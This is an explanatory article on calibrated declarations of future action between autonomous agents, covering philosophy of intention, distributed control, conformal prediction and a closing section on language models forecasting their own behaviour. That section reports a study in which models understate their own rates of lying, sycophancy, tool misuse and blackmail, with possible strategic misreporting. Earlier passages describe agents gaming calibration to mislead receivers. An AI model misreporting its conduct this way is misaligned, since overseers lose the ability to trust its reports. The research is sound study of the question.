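# Calibrated declarations of future action between autonomous agents

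## What a declaration of future action says

A declaration of future action is a message in which an autonomous agent (a robot, a self-driving vehicle, a program acting on someone's behalf) states what it will do, so that other agents can plan around it. A calibrated declaration also gives bounds and a probability, which must match the agent's record. When the agent gives 90%, it should do what it announced about nine times in ten. Aviation and road-vehicle standards have their own forms of such messages, called "intent". The ideas behind these declarations come from robotics, forecasting, game theory and the philosophy of promising, which use some of the same words with different meanings.

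A robot is carrying a pallet through a warehouse towards a junction of two aisles, which has room for one robot at a time. It sends a message to the other robots nearby: "I will cross the junction between 10 and 20 seconds from now, with 90% probability." A second robot coming up the other aisle has to decide whether to brake, hurry or go round.

### The parts of the message

The robot's sentence covers the first four rows of this table. Short messages tend to leave out the last three.

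| Part | What it settles | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent will do | Cross the junction |
| Envelope | The set of times, places or actions within which its behaviour will stay | Any moment from 10 to 20 seconds after sending |
| Stated probability | The chance the agent gives that it will stay inside the envelope | 90% |
| Time horizon | How far ahead the declaration reaches | 20 seconds |
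| Conditions | What must hold for the declaration to apply | No human triggers an emergency stop |
| Expiry | When receivers should stop relying on it | 20 seconds after sending, crossed or not |
| Revision rule | When the agent will replace or withdraw it | As soon as its own estimate for the window drops below 80% |

Conditions need some scrutiny. An emergency stop works as a condition because it sets off lights and a siren, so the second robot can tell whether one occurred. "If nothing delays me" would be useless, because the remaining 10% already covers delays, and a robot that attached this condition could never be wrong. Expiry matters most when the radio fails. If the first robot goes silent after five seconds, the second can't confirm the message it holds and needs to know how long to trust it.

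Existing designs have some of these parts. In *AID* (2025), a path-planning method for teams of robots, each robot summarises its planned future positions as a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve over the map) and sends a new one whenever it replans its trajectory. This gives the team an envelope with soft edges and a simple revision rule. But the method fits the curve to the plan rather than to a record of how closely robots followed past plans, so nothing guarantees that the probabilities are calibrated. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a formal theory of proactive AI systems, defines an intention as a structure with a target, a priority, a condition for staying in force, a condition for ending and a set of permissible behaviours. These correspond fairly well to the action, the conditions, the expiry and the envelope, but the structure doesn't include a probability.

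### Forecast, intention or promise

The robot's sentence can mean three different things. As a forecast, it means the robot expects to be in the junction during that window, perhaps because it has timed itself on many earlier approaches. As a report of a present intention, it means the robot's current plan has it crossing then. As a promise, it means the robot commits to crossing then and others may hold it to that commitment.

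The same sentence can express a prediction or an intention. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* gives the example "I am going to fail this exam", which could come from a student in despair or from one who means to fail on purpose. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, the book that set the terms of the modern discussion, distinguishes the two by the justification the speaker would offer. A robot asked why it will cross would cite its log of past approaches if it were making a prediction, or the need to get the pallet to the loading dock if it were reporting an intention.

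Anscombe also describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists could be identical. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe, explains that when a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper corrects what is in the basket. So if the robot reaches the junction after 25 seconds and it was making a forecast, it has to correct its model of itself. If it was declaring an intention, it should have noticed that it was running late and sped up.

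Each kind of declaration therefore fails differently. A single late crossing does not refute a 90% forecast, which allows for one miss in ten. The forecast fails if the robot had no good grounds for it, which a long record of misses would show. According to Anscombe, a report of intention can be false because the speaker lied or because the speaker did not carry the intention out. Only the lie is a fault in the report when it is sent. If the robot planned to cross and then found a fallen box in its way, it told the truth about its plan. A promise to cross fails if the robot does not cross in the window, even if the promise was sincere. A promise to cross "with 90% probability" is naturally read instead as a probabilistic commitment, in which the robot undertakes to act so that a crossing in the window has at least a 90% chance. One late crossing does not prove a breach of that commitment.

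Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, compares what a speaker owes after a prediction, an announced decision and a promise. On a Friday, someone who has not finally decided about Saturday's anti-war march predicts that he will go, and the organiser reserves him a seat on the coach. He must not deliberately mislead her, he must have reasonable grounds for the prediction, and he must warn her if he changes his mind after reading Saturday's newspapers. Only a promise would oblige him to go. If he instead announces a firm decision to go, he has the same duties as with the prediction, and he can add "but I'm not promising" without making it less sensible for her to keep the seat.

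Owens argues that promises exist to give one person authority over another's action, and that the wish for information cannot explain them. Suppose you would enjoy a party only if I stayed away, and I tell you that my doctor expects a vaccine to keep me in bed for 48 hours. That forecast may be a better assurance than any declared intention of mine, yet if the doctor turns out to be wrong, I am free to come, perhaps after warning you. Other philosophers, including Thomas Scanlon, trace promissory duties to our interest in relying on what others will do. If Owens is right, a well-grounded forecast and a timely warning are enough for a second robot that only needs to avoid a collision. It has more reason to seek a promise when the first robot would gain by changing its plan.

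Engineers do not always use the word "promise" this way. In promise theory, a framework for describing systems of independent agents, a promise signals what an agent intends and is "neither a guarantee, nor an obligation" (Burgess, *Quantitative Promise Theory*, 2026). Owens would call that a report of intention. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) surveyed research on tools with which people and AI create things together, and found that in almost all the papers the system does not distinguish a user's tentative intention from a commitment or a concrete plan. The survey concerns people instructing software, but robots that instruct or inform each other could easily have the same problem. The simplest fix is for the sender to label its message as a forecast, an intention or a promise.

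### How firm an intention is

An intention would be of little use to others if the agent dropped it whenever something slightly better came along. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried to say exactly how firm it has to be, by listing the circumstances in which an agent may let a goal go. Their building block is the persistent goal. In the version that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give, an agent *x* has a persistent goal *p*, held for a reason *q*, when

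$$\mathrm{BEL}(x,\neg p)\;\wedge\;\mathrm{GOAL}(x,\Diamond p)\;\wedge\;\mathrm{UNTIL}\big[\mathrm{BEL}(x,p)\vee\mathrm{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p)\vee\mathrm{BEL}(x,\neg q)\big]\;\mathrm{GOAL}(x,\Diamond p)$$

An agent has a persistent goal *p*, held for a reason *q*, when it believes that *p* is not yet true, wants it to become true at some point, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* has come true, that *p* never will, or that *q* no longer holds. An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that it was doing so. This belief requirement rules out accidents. If a robot loses track of its position and rolls through the junction thinking it is still in the aisle, it has not crossed in the way it intended.

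Our robot may therefore give up its intention once it has crossed, once it judges the crossing impossible, or once someone cancels the order for the pallet. The reason, *q*, is a convenient place to put a declaration's conditions and expiry. Levesque and colleagues suggest that, for goals two agents share, *q* could lapse on an expiry date.

The definition still falls well short of a declaration. The symbol ◇ means "at some point in the future", so a robot that crosses days later still satisfies it, and *p* itself has to specify the 10-to-20-second window. The definition includes no probability. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that Cohen and Levesque do not analyse the "other reasons" for which an agent abandons a goal, and those reasons cover much of what a receiver worries about. The commitment is also private. Levesque and colleagues imagine a driver who is leading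 another home, realises that he does not know the way, and speeds off. He has broken no rule of individual intention, since he now thinks the goal impossible, but the driver behind him is lost, an outcome that a revision rule is meant to prevent.

Treating the robot's message purely as a belief about its own future would leave out its intention, and Singh argues in the book chapter *Intentions* that the two are distinct. An agent may believe that it will do something without being ready to try again if the first attempt fails, and it may intend to do something without being sure of success. A robot can therefore fully intend to cross and still give only a 90% chance that it will.

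### Why receivers want to be told

The second robot can see the first robot's position and speed by watching, but it has to guess the destination and route, which the first robot knows. If the first robot slows down ten metres before the junction, it might be about to turn off or let someone pass, or it might just have a heavy load.

*With Whom to Communicate* (Serra-Gómez, Brito and colleagues, 2020) describes three options for drones that can see one another but don't know one another's plans. A drone can assume that its neighbours will keep their present velocity, which is unsafe if fast-moving neighbours change velocity. It can stay inside a small zone that is safe whatever the others do, but this makes its flight overcautious and inefficient. Or all the drones can broadcast their plans constantly, which works but burdens the network with mostly unimportant messages. The paper proposes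 that each drone instead learn when to request another drone's plan, and which drone to ask.

*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit of sharing plans in a simulation of cars that communicate by radio. On a six-lane highway, a car that needed to change lanes asked a car in the next lane to make room. When cars predicted their neighbours' movements by assuming constant speed, 57% of these attempts succeeded in lighter traffic and 41% in denser traffic. When cars shared their plans, 85% and 79% succeeded. Failed attempts fell from 3.1 to 0.7 per vehicle per hour in lighter traffic, and from 5.2 to 1.6 in denser traffic. These gains are probably close to the most that sharing plans can achieve, because the simulation did not model cars that wrongly predict their own movements. It computed the neighbours'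 future paths, out to 500 metres ahead, from the same rules that moved them.

A declaration can be useful without revealing the whole plan. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) give the example of Kate and Dan, who cook dinner together. Kate does not need to know how Dan makes his lasagna, but she does need to know if he wants their only pan at the same time as she does. Similarly, our second robot needs to know if the first will use the junction at the same time, but not what the pallet contains, where it is going or what route it will take after the crossing.

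People can also receive these declarations. Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating uncertainty* that autonomous vehicles should calibrate their own uncertainty and communicate both intent and confidence to the people around them. This is a perspective paper and does not measure the effect of doing so.

### What declaring costs

Declaring an action takes away some of the sender's flexibility. Suppose that five seconds after sending its message, the robot learns of a quicker route that avoids the junction. The second robot has already braked for it, so switching would waste that effort. If the robot switches often, others will learn to ignore its messages. Singh accepts that persistence helps agents infer one another's strategies and coordinate, but notes that an agent that persisted forever would end up acting on intentions that no longer served it. He doubts that any purely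 qualitative rule can determine how long to persist, since the answer depends on the advantages and disadvantages of the actions and on how much computation it takes to work them out. The sender can keep more freedom by declaring a wider envelope, but this leaves the receivers with less.

A declaration also exposes the robot that makes it to exploitation. If two competing companies run robots on the same warehouse floor, a rival robot that hears the declaration can dash into the junction at second nine, relying on the first robot to stop for it. Or it can take the last free charging bay while the first robot is crossing. A teammate would use the same information to keep out of the way, so the risk depends on who is listening and what its goals are.

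### Calibrated, sharp and honest

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. The robot's policy might be to drive at one metre per second and stop if anything comes within two metres. An agent can know its policy perfectly and still be unsure what it will do, because it does not know what it will observe. The 90% mostly reflects this uncertainty.

An agent conforms when it stays inside the declared envelope, and it is calibrated when its stated probabilities match its conformance rates over many declarations. If the robot has said "90%" a thousand times, it should have conformed about 900 times. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) defines perfect calibration for forecasts in general as κ(*q*) = *q* for every probability *q* that a predictor issues, where κ(*q*) is the true chance of the event in the cases where it issues *q*.

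Sharpness is how narrow the envelopes are. "Between 10 and 20 seconds" is sharper than "between 5 and 60 seconds" and gives the second robot more information. Padding is declaring a wider envelope than one's uncertainty warrants. A robot is padding if it is 90% sure of the 10-to-20-second window but announces 5 to 60 seconds, still with 90% confidence. This will be visible in its record, because it will conform nearly every time instead of nine times in ten.

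Honesty is agreement between what an agent declares and what it privately plans or expects at that moment. A robot's expectation can be, for example, the number its planner has just computed. *Decision Taking versus Promise Issuing* (2013) has a similar idea, "real intention", in which the announcement corresponds to what the agent expects to happen or to do. A robot that plans to wait but announces a crossing to keep others out of the junction is dishonest, even if its plan then changes and it crosses on time.

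A declaration can have some of these qualities without the others. A robot that always declares "I will cross within the next hour, with 99.9% probability" may be perfectly calibrated but no use to anyone at the junction. Another robot may report exactly what its planner computes, but if the planner doesn't account for wear on the wheels, the robot may cross within its 90% windows only 70% of the time. This second robot is honest but miscalibrated, so it needs a better model of itself, not punishment for lying.

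The hardest case to spot is a robot that has a good average but misleads in the cases that matter. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) show how this can happen with a weather forecaster who knows that each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.8. The truthful forecasts are an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. In their ten-day example, it rains on four of the five days with an 80% forecast and one of the five with a 20% forecast, so the forecaster passes a calibration test. A forecaster who blurs these into 60% and 40% also passes, with rain on three of five days and two of five. Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, a forecaster who knows the true chances can blend them in any proportions that keep the averages right and still be calibrated. A forecaster with a stake in what the listener does can therefore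 choose the blend that suits it.

Suppose that our robot's true chance of crossing in its window is 99% with a light load and 81% with a heavy one, that half its trips are of each kind, and that it knows these figures but declares 90% every time. After a thousand declarations it has missed 100 times, so its record looks perfectly calibrated. But 95 of those misses came on the 500 heavy trips, where receivers were planning for about 50, and a late robot probably blocks the junction longest when it is carrying a heavy pallet. A receiver could catch this by keeping separate records for light and heavy trips, but only if it can see the load as well as the messages.

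## How an agent computes an envelope it can keep

The warehouse robot can arrive at "10 to 20 seconds, with 90% probability" in three ways. It can simulate itself many times and see when it usually crosses, choose a path in advance and keep to it, or look up how wrong its earlier predictions were and allow for errors of that size. Real systems mix these methods, but each relies on its own assumptions and fails when they are wrong.

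### Simulating one's own policy

To simulate itself, an agent needs its policy, a model of how the world responds to its actions, and a distribution for whatever it can't know yet, such as wheel slip and traffic. The robot draws one possible future from that distribution, runs its policy through it and records when it crosses the junction. It does this 1,000 times and sorts the crossing times. If 50 are under 10 seconds and 50 are over 20 seconds, the envelope is 10 to 20 seconds, which covers the middle 90% of the runs.

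If the simulator were perfect, a window computed from 1,000 runs would contain the real crossing about 88% to 92% of the time, and more runs would narrow that range. But no number of runs will correct a simulator that underestimates wheel slip.

*Intent-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Informative Path Planning* (Yang, Cao and Sartoretti, 2023) describes a learned system of this kind for teams of robots that map a quantity such as gas concentration on a limited travel budget. Before each move, a robot samples several paths from its own policy, fits a Gaussian to the waypoints and broadcasts the mean and covariance. Its teammates add the Gaussians they receive into a map of where the others are likely to go, which their policies take as an input. In simulations with three robots, each able to travel three times the width of the area, adding this map to the method cut the uncertainty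 left in the important regions from 13.39 to 8.25, a reduction of 38%. At the other budgets tested, the reduction was between 15% and 35%.

These figures measure how useful the messages were, not how well calibrated, and they may not have been well calibrated. The robots sampled only eight paths at a time, too few to estimate a 5% tail. Each robot also assumed in its simulations that its teammates stood still. Finally, a single Gaussian can't represent a choice between routes. If half the sampled paths go left round a rack and half go right, the distribution is centred on the rack.

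Replanning causes more trouble. Yang and colleagues compared their system with a conventional planner whose robots shared whole paths but replanned after covering a short stretch. The remaining uncertainty was 16.90 when the planned paths were about a third as long as the area is wide, and 151.59 when they were nearly as long as the area is wide. Yang and colleagues blame the long paths that robots shared and then didn't follow. The longer horizon also changed how each robot chose its own route, so the shared paths may not explain the whole increase. Still, an agent that declares its current plan is declaring something it expects to replace. It should instead simulate its whole policy, including replanning, but then it has to solve a planning problem at every simulated step.

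Step-by-step simulation is slow, and an error in one step carries over into the next. *AID*, the successor to the 2023 system, instead generates whole paths at once with a diffusion model, which gradually refines random noise into a path. With ten robots, total planning time for a mission fell from 312 to 67 seconds, and the maps were about as good. Each robot plans eight steps and executes two before planning again, so the last six steps of any path it shares may change. A language-model agent can sample its own next actions in a similar way, but the samples may not predict what it will do.

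### Staying in a tube around a declared path

A robot can instead announce a path and then steer to stay close to it. Engineers call the region around the path a tube. The usual tool is model predictive control, also called receding horizon control. The robot plans some seconds ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, measures where it is, and plans again. In the distributed version, each robot does this for itself, using the plans its neighbours have sent.

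Without some restriction, each new plan could depart from the one the neighbours hold. Dunbar and Murray (2006), in *Distributed receding horizon control for multi-vehicle formation stabilization*, therefore limit the change at each update:

$$\|z_i^{p}(\tau;t_k)-\hat z_i(\tau;t_k)\|\le \delta^2\kappa \qquad \text{for all } \tau\in[t_k,\,t_k+T]$$

Here $z_i^{p}$ is the path vehicle *i* is planning at update time $t_k$, and $\hat z_i$ is the path its neighbours assume from its last message. *T* is how far ahead the vehicle plans, δ is the time between updates, and κ is a constant the designer chooses. At every future moment, the planned path must lie within δ²κ of the assumed one.

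Small changes can add up over the roughly *T*/δ updates a vehicle makes during its plan, so it may end as far as *T*δκ from the position it first declared. Suppose our robot plans 20 seconds ahead, updates every half second and uses κ = 0.2 metres per second squared. Each update can move its planned position by up to 5 centimetres, so after 40 updates the robot is at most 2 metres from the position it first declared. If it updated twice as often, the limit would be 1 metre.

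The limit ties the vehicles to their first plans, and Dunbar and Murray warn that the vehicles' response will only be as good as their initial one. They also assume that vehicles move exactly as their models predict, so the limit covers changes of plan but not physical errors such as skids. In their simulations, the vehicles converged well without the limit. A formation may not need it in practice, but a receiver still benefits from knowing how wrong the last message can be.

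Farina and Scattolini (2012), in *Distributed predictive control*, use tubes for systems that physically affect one another, such as the heated rooms of a building. Farina, Betti and colleagues, in *A review on distributed predictive control*, explain how the method copes with disturbances. Each subsystem sends a reference path $\tilde x$ and guarantees that its real state *x* will stay in a neighbourhood around it:

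$$x_k \in \tilde x_k \oplus E$$

The symbol ⊕ means that *x* equals the reference plus some offset from the set *E*. This set has to cover two kinds of deviation. The subsystem's current plan may differ from the reference it sent, and its real state may differ from its current plan. If *E* allowed our robot 80 centimetres, it could keep 30 for adjusting its plan and 50 for disturbances that push it off course. A feedback controller corrects for these disturbances, steering back harder when the error is larger. The designer chooses the allowance for disturbances so that, once the error is inside it, no disturbance of the assumed size can push it out. The neighbours' deviations count as disturbances too, so a subsystem whose neighbours have wide tubes needs more room.

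Neighbours need to know only one another's reference paths, not one another's dynamics. In normal operation, a subsystem adds one new point to the end of its reference path at each step and, as Farina and Scattolini stress in *Distributed non-cooperative MPC with neighbor-to-neighbor communication*, never rewrites the existing points.

A simulated envelope describes what the robot will probably do, whereas the robot makes a tube true by restricting its own actions, as Anscombe's shopper makes the basket match the list. *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023), a study of highway merging, similarly treats a declared intent as something the sender chooses and then has to comply with. A tube does not come with a probability. The robot is certain to stay inside it as long as disturbances stay within the assumed bounds, so if the robot declares 90%, that has to be the chance that the disturbances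 stay within those bounds.

Under this restriction, the robot gives up some speed and space. Suppose the junction is 12 metres away and the robot's top speed is one metre per second. If it plans to drive at top speed, it will arrive after 12 seconds, and a declared window of 11 to 13 seconds allows only one second of delay. If it plans to drive at 0.8 metres per second, it will arrive after 15 seconds. It can then declare an equally narrow window of 14 to 16 seconds and still keep to it after a four-second stop at the start, by driving the whole distance at top speed. The slower plan adds three seconds to every trip without a delay.

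The same method works for space. *An STL Formulation for Intent-Expressive Motion Planning and Intent Estimation* (Gah and Yong, 2024) describes a planner that shrinks the area it may use by the size of the possible error, so that the whole tube of possible positions stays clear of obstacles. With an error of 50 centimetres to either side, a three-metre aisle leaves two metres for the planned path, before counting the robot's own width. The agents send no messages, but convey their goals by choosing paths whose tubes separate early, so that an onlooker can tell which goal an agent is heading for.

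A tube has to hold in the worst case, so it usually leaves capacity unused. In a simulation by Farina and Scattolini, the planned control input reached its limit while the actual input was still far from it, although overall performance was close to that of a central controller.

A surprise larger than the assumed bounds takes much more work to handle. Farina and colleagues say that all the subsystems must then recalculate their reference paths, not just the one that was hit. The simplest way to do this is to keep a central controller running in the background, which gives up much of the advantage of a distributed system. Otherwise, neighbours have to exchange messages over several rounds. If a forklift drops a crate in the aisle, our robot can't rely on its tube, and every robot that planned around it may need a new path.

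### Setting the width from past errors

Conformal prediction takes any predictor, good or bad, and sets the width of the envelope from a record of its errors. The robot needs a predicted crossing time for each trip and a set of *N* past trips that it did not use to build the predictor. For each of these it computes a score, which here is the number of seconds between the predicted and the actual crossing. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks one as the half-width of its window. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the standard rule, where α is the permitted chance of a miss:

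$$q = s_{(k)}, \qquad k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

Here $s_{(k)}$ is the *k*-th smallest score, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past trips and α = 10%, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 5 seconds and the robot predicts a crossing 15 seconds from now, it declares a 90% probability of crossing 10 to 20 seconds from now.

The rule relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the past trips and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The error on the new trip is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error. This holds for any error distribution, even if the predictor is inaccurate. A robot whose planner ignores the wear on its wheels still gets a valid window, though a wide one, which the scoring rules covered later penalise.

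The rule gives no usable answer with very few trips. For a 90% window, the robot needs at least nine trips, because with only eight, *k* would be 9 and there would be no ninth score to pick.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 trips the robot might have collected. An unlucky set with too many smooth trips will give a window that is too narrow every time the robot uses it. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses a stricter rule that guards against this. To be 95% sure that its set of trips gives a window with at least 90% coverage, the robot has to use the 95th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 90th.

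Both rules average over light and heavy loads, so neither solves the problem of the robot that is more reliable with light ones. The robot would have to calibrate separately for each kind of load, with enough trips of each. Both rules also fail if conditions change. If the wheels keep wearing down, new errors will tend to be larger than old ones, and the window will be too narrow until the robot replaces the old trips in its calibration data with recent ones.

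### One moment or the whole path

A crossing time is a single number, but a robot that declares its position at each of the next twenty seconds makes twenty statements. Getting each statement right 95% of the time is much easier than getting all twenty right on 95% of trips. If the errors at different steps were independent, all twenty would be right on only about 36% of trips (0.95²⁰).

Real errors are not independent, since a robot that is late at second eight is usually still late at second nine. The whole path would hold on 95% of trips if the misses always came together, but could hold on 0% if no trip had more than one miss. A per-step figure is therefore of very little use to a receiver that needs the whole path to hold, and any 95% rule, including the one for drones, has to specify what it counts.

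The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of failure among the steps. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) uses it to cover a whole prediction horizon, allowing a failure probability of δ/*H* at each of *H* steps to keep the total within δ. A 5% limit over twenty steps allows 0.25% per step, so each step needs 99.75% coverage. The chance of at least one miss can't be more than the sum of the chances at each step, so the limit holds however the errors are related. But the conformal rule needs at least 399 past trips to give a 99.75% envelope, compared with 19 for a 95% one, and the envelopes will be wide.

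Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid the correction by giving each trip a single score, the largest error at any step:

$$s=\max_{0\le t\le T}\|\hat y_t-y_t\|$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the predicted position at time *t* and $y_t$ is the actual one. The 95% quantile of these scores gives a tube that contains the whole path with 95% probability, and 19 trips are enough to compute it. The tube has the same width at every step, so it is wider than necessary near the start, where errors are usually small. Dividing each error by its typical size at that step before taking the maximum would make the tube narrower there. A robot that simulates itself can similarly widen its band until 95% of simulated paths fit entirely inside.

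### When others react to the declaration

Suppose the robot collected its 99 trips before it had a radio, when it sometimes had to wait for other robots that reached the junction first. Now it announces its window, the others brake for it, and it crosses after eight seconds, before the window has opened. If it recalibrates on the new trips, it will announce an earlier window, the others will respond to that, and the data will shift again. Exchangeability fails because the declaration changes the conditions. Trips simulated without the message have the same problem.

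Recent work on this loop mostly concerns agents predicting others rather than themselves. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls it "endogenous distribution shift". A vehicle that allows for uncertainty about its neighbours drives differently, and the neighbours respond. Binny recalibrates repeatedly and gives conditions under which the process converges, though this doesn't protect anyone who relies on the predictions before then. In simulations with two and three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods.

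Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a guarantee for every round. A car starts with a margin already known to be safe, such as two metres around a pedestrian's predicted path, and drives the same plan many times. If pedestrians stray less than two metres, the car can use a smaller margin. But it will then drive differently, so it first adds an allowance for how they might react:

$$\Delta_{\text{path}}\le\beta_T\,\Delta_{\text{controls}}$$

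Here $\Delta_{\text{path}}$ is the most the pedestrian's position can shift at any moment when the car switches to its new plan, and $\Delta_{\text{controls}}$ is the largest change in the car's controls at any step. The constant $\beta_T$ reflects how strongly pedestrians react. The car adds this bound to the margin it computed from the latest runs. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires at least 150 runs in every round.

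The weak point is $\beta_T$. Someone has to know or bound it in advance, and it exists only if small changes in the car's plan cause small changes in the pedestrian's path. This condition often fails at a junction, where the second robot either brakes or goes first. Moving the declared window by half a second could change which it does, and so change the first robot's crossing time by several seconds. The allowance would then have to be so large that the window would be too wide to be useful.

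Cherenson and Panagou extend this approach to whole teams, where each robot's safety margin affects how the others move. They conclude that such margins can't generally be calibrated offline. Because robots on the same mission influence one another, their method treats a whole mission as one data point and gives it one score for each type of robot. The designer can allow a set number of failures, for instance by requiring only four out of five robots to keep track of a target. After each batch of missions, the method updates the margins and guarantees the new ones by adding a bound on how much the update itself could change the scores. AdaptNC, another recent method they discuss, adjusts its thresholds as it runs but guarantees only the long-run average, so a receiver could face a long run of bad declarations as long as good ones made up for it later.

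The loop is most direct when two agents declare to each other. Suppose both robots announce that they will cross between 10 and 20 seconds from now. Each hears the other and decides to wait, so both declarations turn out false, although both robots were honest. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021) calls this "message deceiving" and avoids it by letting only one side declare. The leader announces its action and keeps to it, and the follower adapts. Dunbar and Murray's limit instead lets both vehicles adapt to each other, but by at most δ²κ at each update. That is enough for two vehicles adjusting their spacing, but not for two robots due at the junction at second 15, where one has to give way by several seconds.

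## Whether language-model agents can forecast their own behaviour

Suppose a language model drives the warehouse robot, reading a text description of its surroundings and choosing one action at a time. It can write "I will cross the junction between 10 and 20 seconds from now, with 90% probability" as easily as a planner can, but it has no explicit plan to simulate and no path to stay close to. It generates the 90% as text, and the computation that produces this number may be largely unrelated to the one that later chooses the actions.

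A model's statement about itself is useful only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could infer. People often have this advantage over outsiders, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behaviour. The same paper describes a case where a language model only appears to have privileged access. A model that has just written a sentence can report its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, but a different model that reads the same prompt and sentence can infer the temperature equally well. An accurate self-report is therefore little evidence of privileged access until someone has compared it with an outsider's guess.

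### Predicted rates against measured rates

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison on nine behavioural evaluations, including ones for demographic bias, lying under pressure, tool misuse and blackmail. Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the conditions are school and university subjects. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, a user insists on a different answer, and the measured rate is how often the model gives in. It might give in on 10% of the law questions and 40% of the chemistry questions. Blandfort and Pawar asked the model to predict its rate for each condition, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the predictions don't help distinguish high-rate conditions from low-rate ones.

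The tests covered six small and mid-sized models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.7 Plus) and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Each larger model ran with and without written reasoning, which makes twelve entries. The tests took place between June and August 2026, and newer models already exist.

| What the predictor has to go on | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | Someone else |
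|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models, about themselves) |
| The model's measured record in other conditions | +0.19 | – | +0.28 (one outside model) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models, about themselves) |

The +0.24 is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the models did just as well when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" (+0.28, a difference within the margin of error). Averaging what the other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than that model's own answer did. Each model's predictions also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27).

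The record improved the model's predictions, but not because it was the model's own. Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model, made better predictions from the same record than the model itself did. In a further test, the six smaller models were given one another's records as well as their own, and they predicted their own behaviour no better than the others'.

These comparisons would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the measurable variation is specific to one model:

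$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in the measurements. The share is about 0.04 for knowledge questions, because the same subjects are hard for different models. It is about 0.97 for a test in which the model plays an airline's customer-service agent and a user keeps pushing for something the airline's policy forbids.

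Of the nine tests, the airline test is the closest to a working agent's situation, and no method predicted it well. The correlation was +0.11 when models saw the opening of the conversation and predicted their own behaviour, and –0.09 when they predicted the behaviour of AI agents in general. The average behaviour of the other models, the best predictor overall at +0.53, also scored –0.09. These figures are rough because they rest on only seven conditions. Blandfort and Pawar add that a model may do badly here because long conversations are hard to forecast, not because it lacks self-knowledge.

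There is a little evidence that models have self-knowledge. After allowing for what the other models' average behaviour predicts, self-predictions made from the exact questions still added a correlation of +0.12, mostly on demographic bias and sycophancy. But the model may instead have read the questions in a way that the other models' behaviour doesn't capture.

A language model can also simulate itself, as the robot did with its 1,000 runs. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write imaginary scenarios from a description of each situation, then ran the models through them and counted what the models did. These counts had an average correlation of only +0.14 with behaviour in the real tests, though the correlation reached +0.56 on the evaluation that includes blackmail. A bad imaginary scenario distorts the forecast, as does a simulator that underestimates wheel slip.

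### Answers that flatter

The models' predictions were also biased in their own favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models asked to predict from a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, they gave higher rates for themselves.

Part of the reason is that the two questions prompt different kinds of answer. Asked how often "you" would give in, a model tends to state a policy, "I would not", and put the rate at zero. In a comparison of wordings on the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was about AI agents in general. In Anscombe's terms, the model has stated an intention when the researchers wanted a prediction. A receiver that takes "I would not" as a forecast will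 be too confident that the model won't give in.

Explaining the test more fully can make the predictions worse. When the prompt spelled out that the behaviour in question was picking a wrong answer to earn points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75% to zero. Letting models avoid admitting to any particular behaviour didn't help either. In one version, they reported only how many behaviours on a list they would show, and their predictions didn't correlate with their behaviour. This suggests that the models weren't simply hiding what they knew, although Blandfort and Pawar accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

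### Larger models and further training

Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar compared larger and smaller models on four evaluations with short exchanges, because some of the larger models hardly ever misbehaved on the others, leaving nothing to predict. The correlation between self-reports and behaviour was 0.02 higher for the larger models (95% interval –0.12 to +0.17). When the models saw the exact questions, the correlations were +0.36 for the larger models and +0.32 for the smaller ones. The 95% interval for the difference is wide enough to include a real improvement, so this is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

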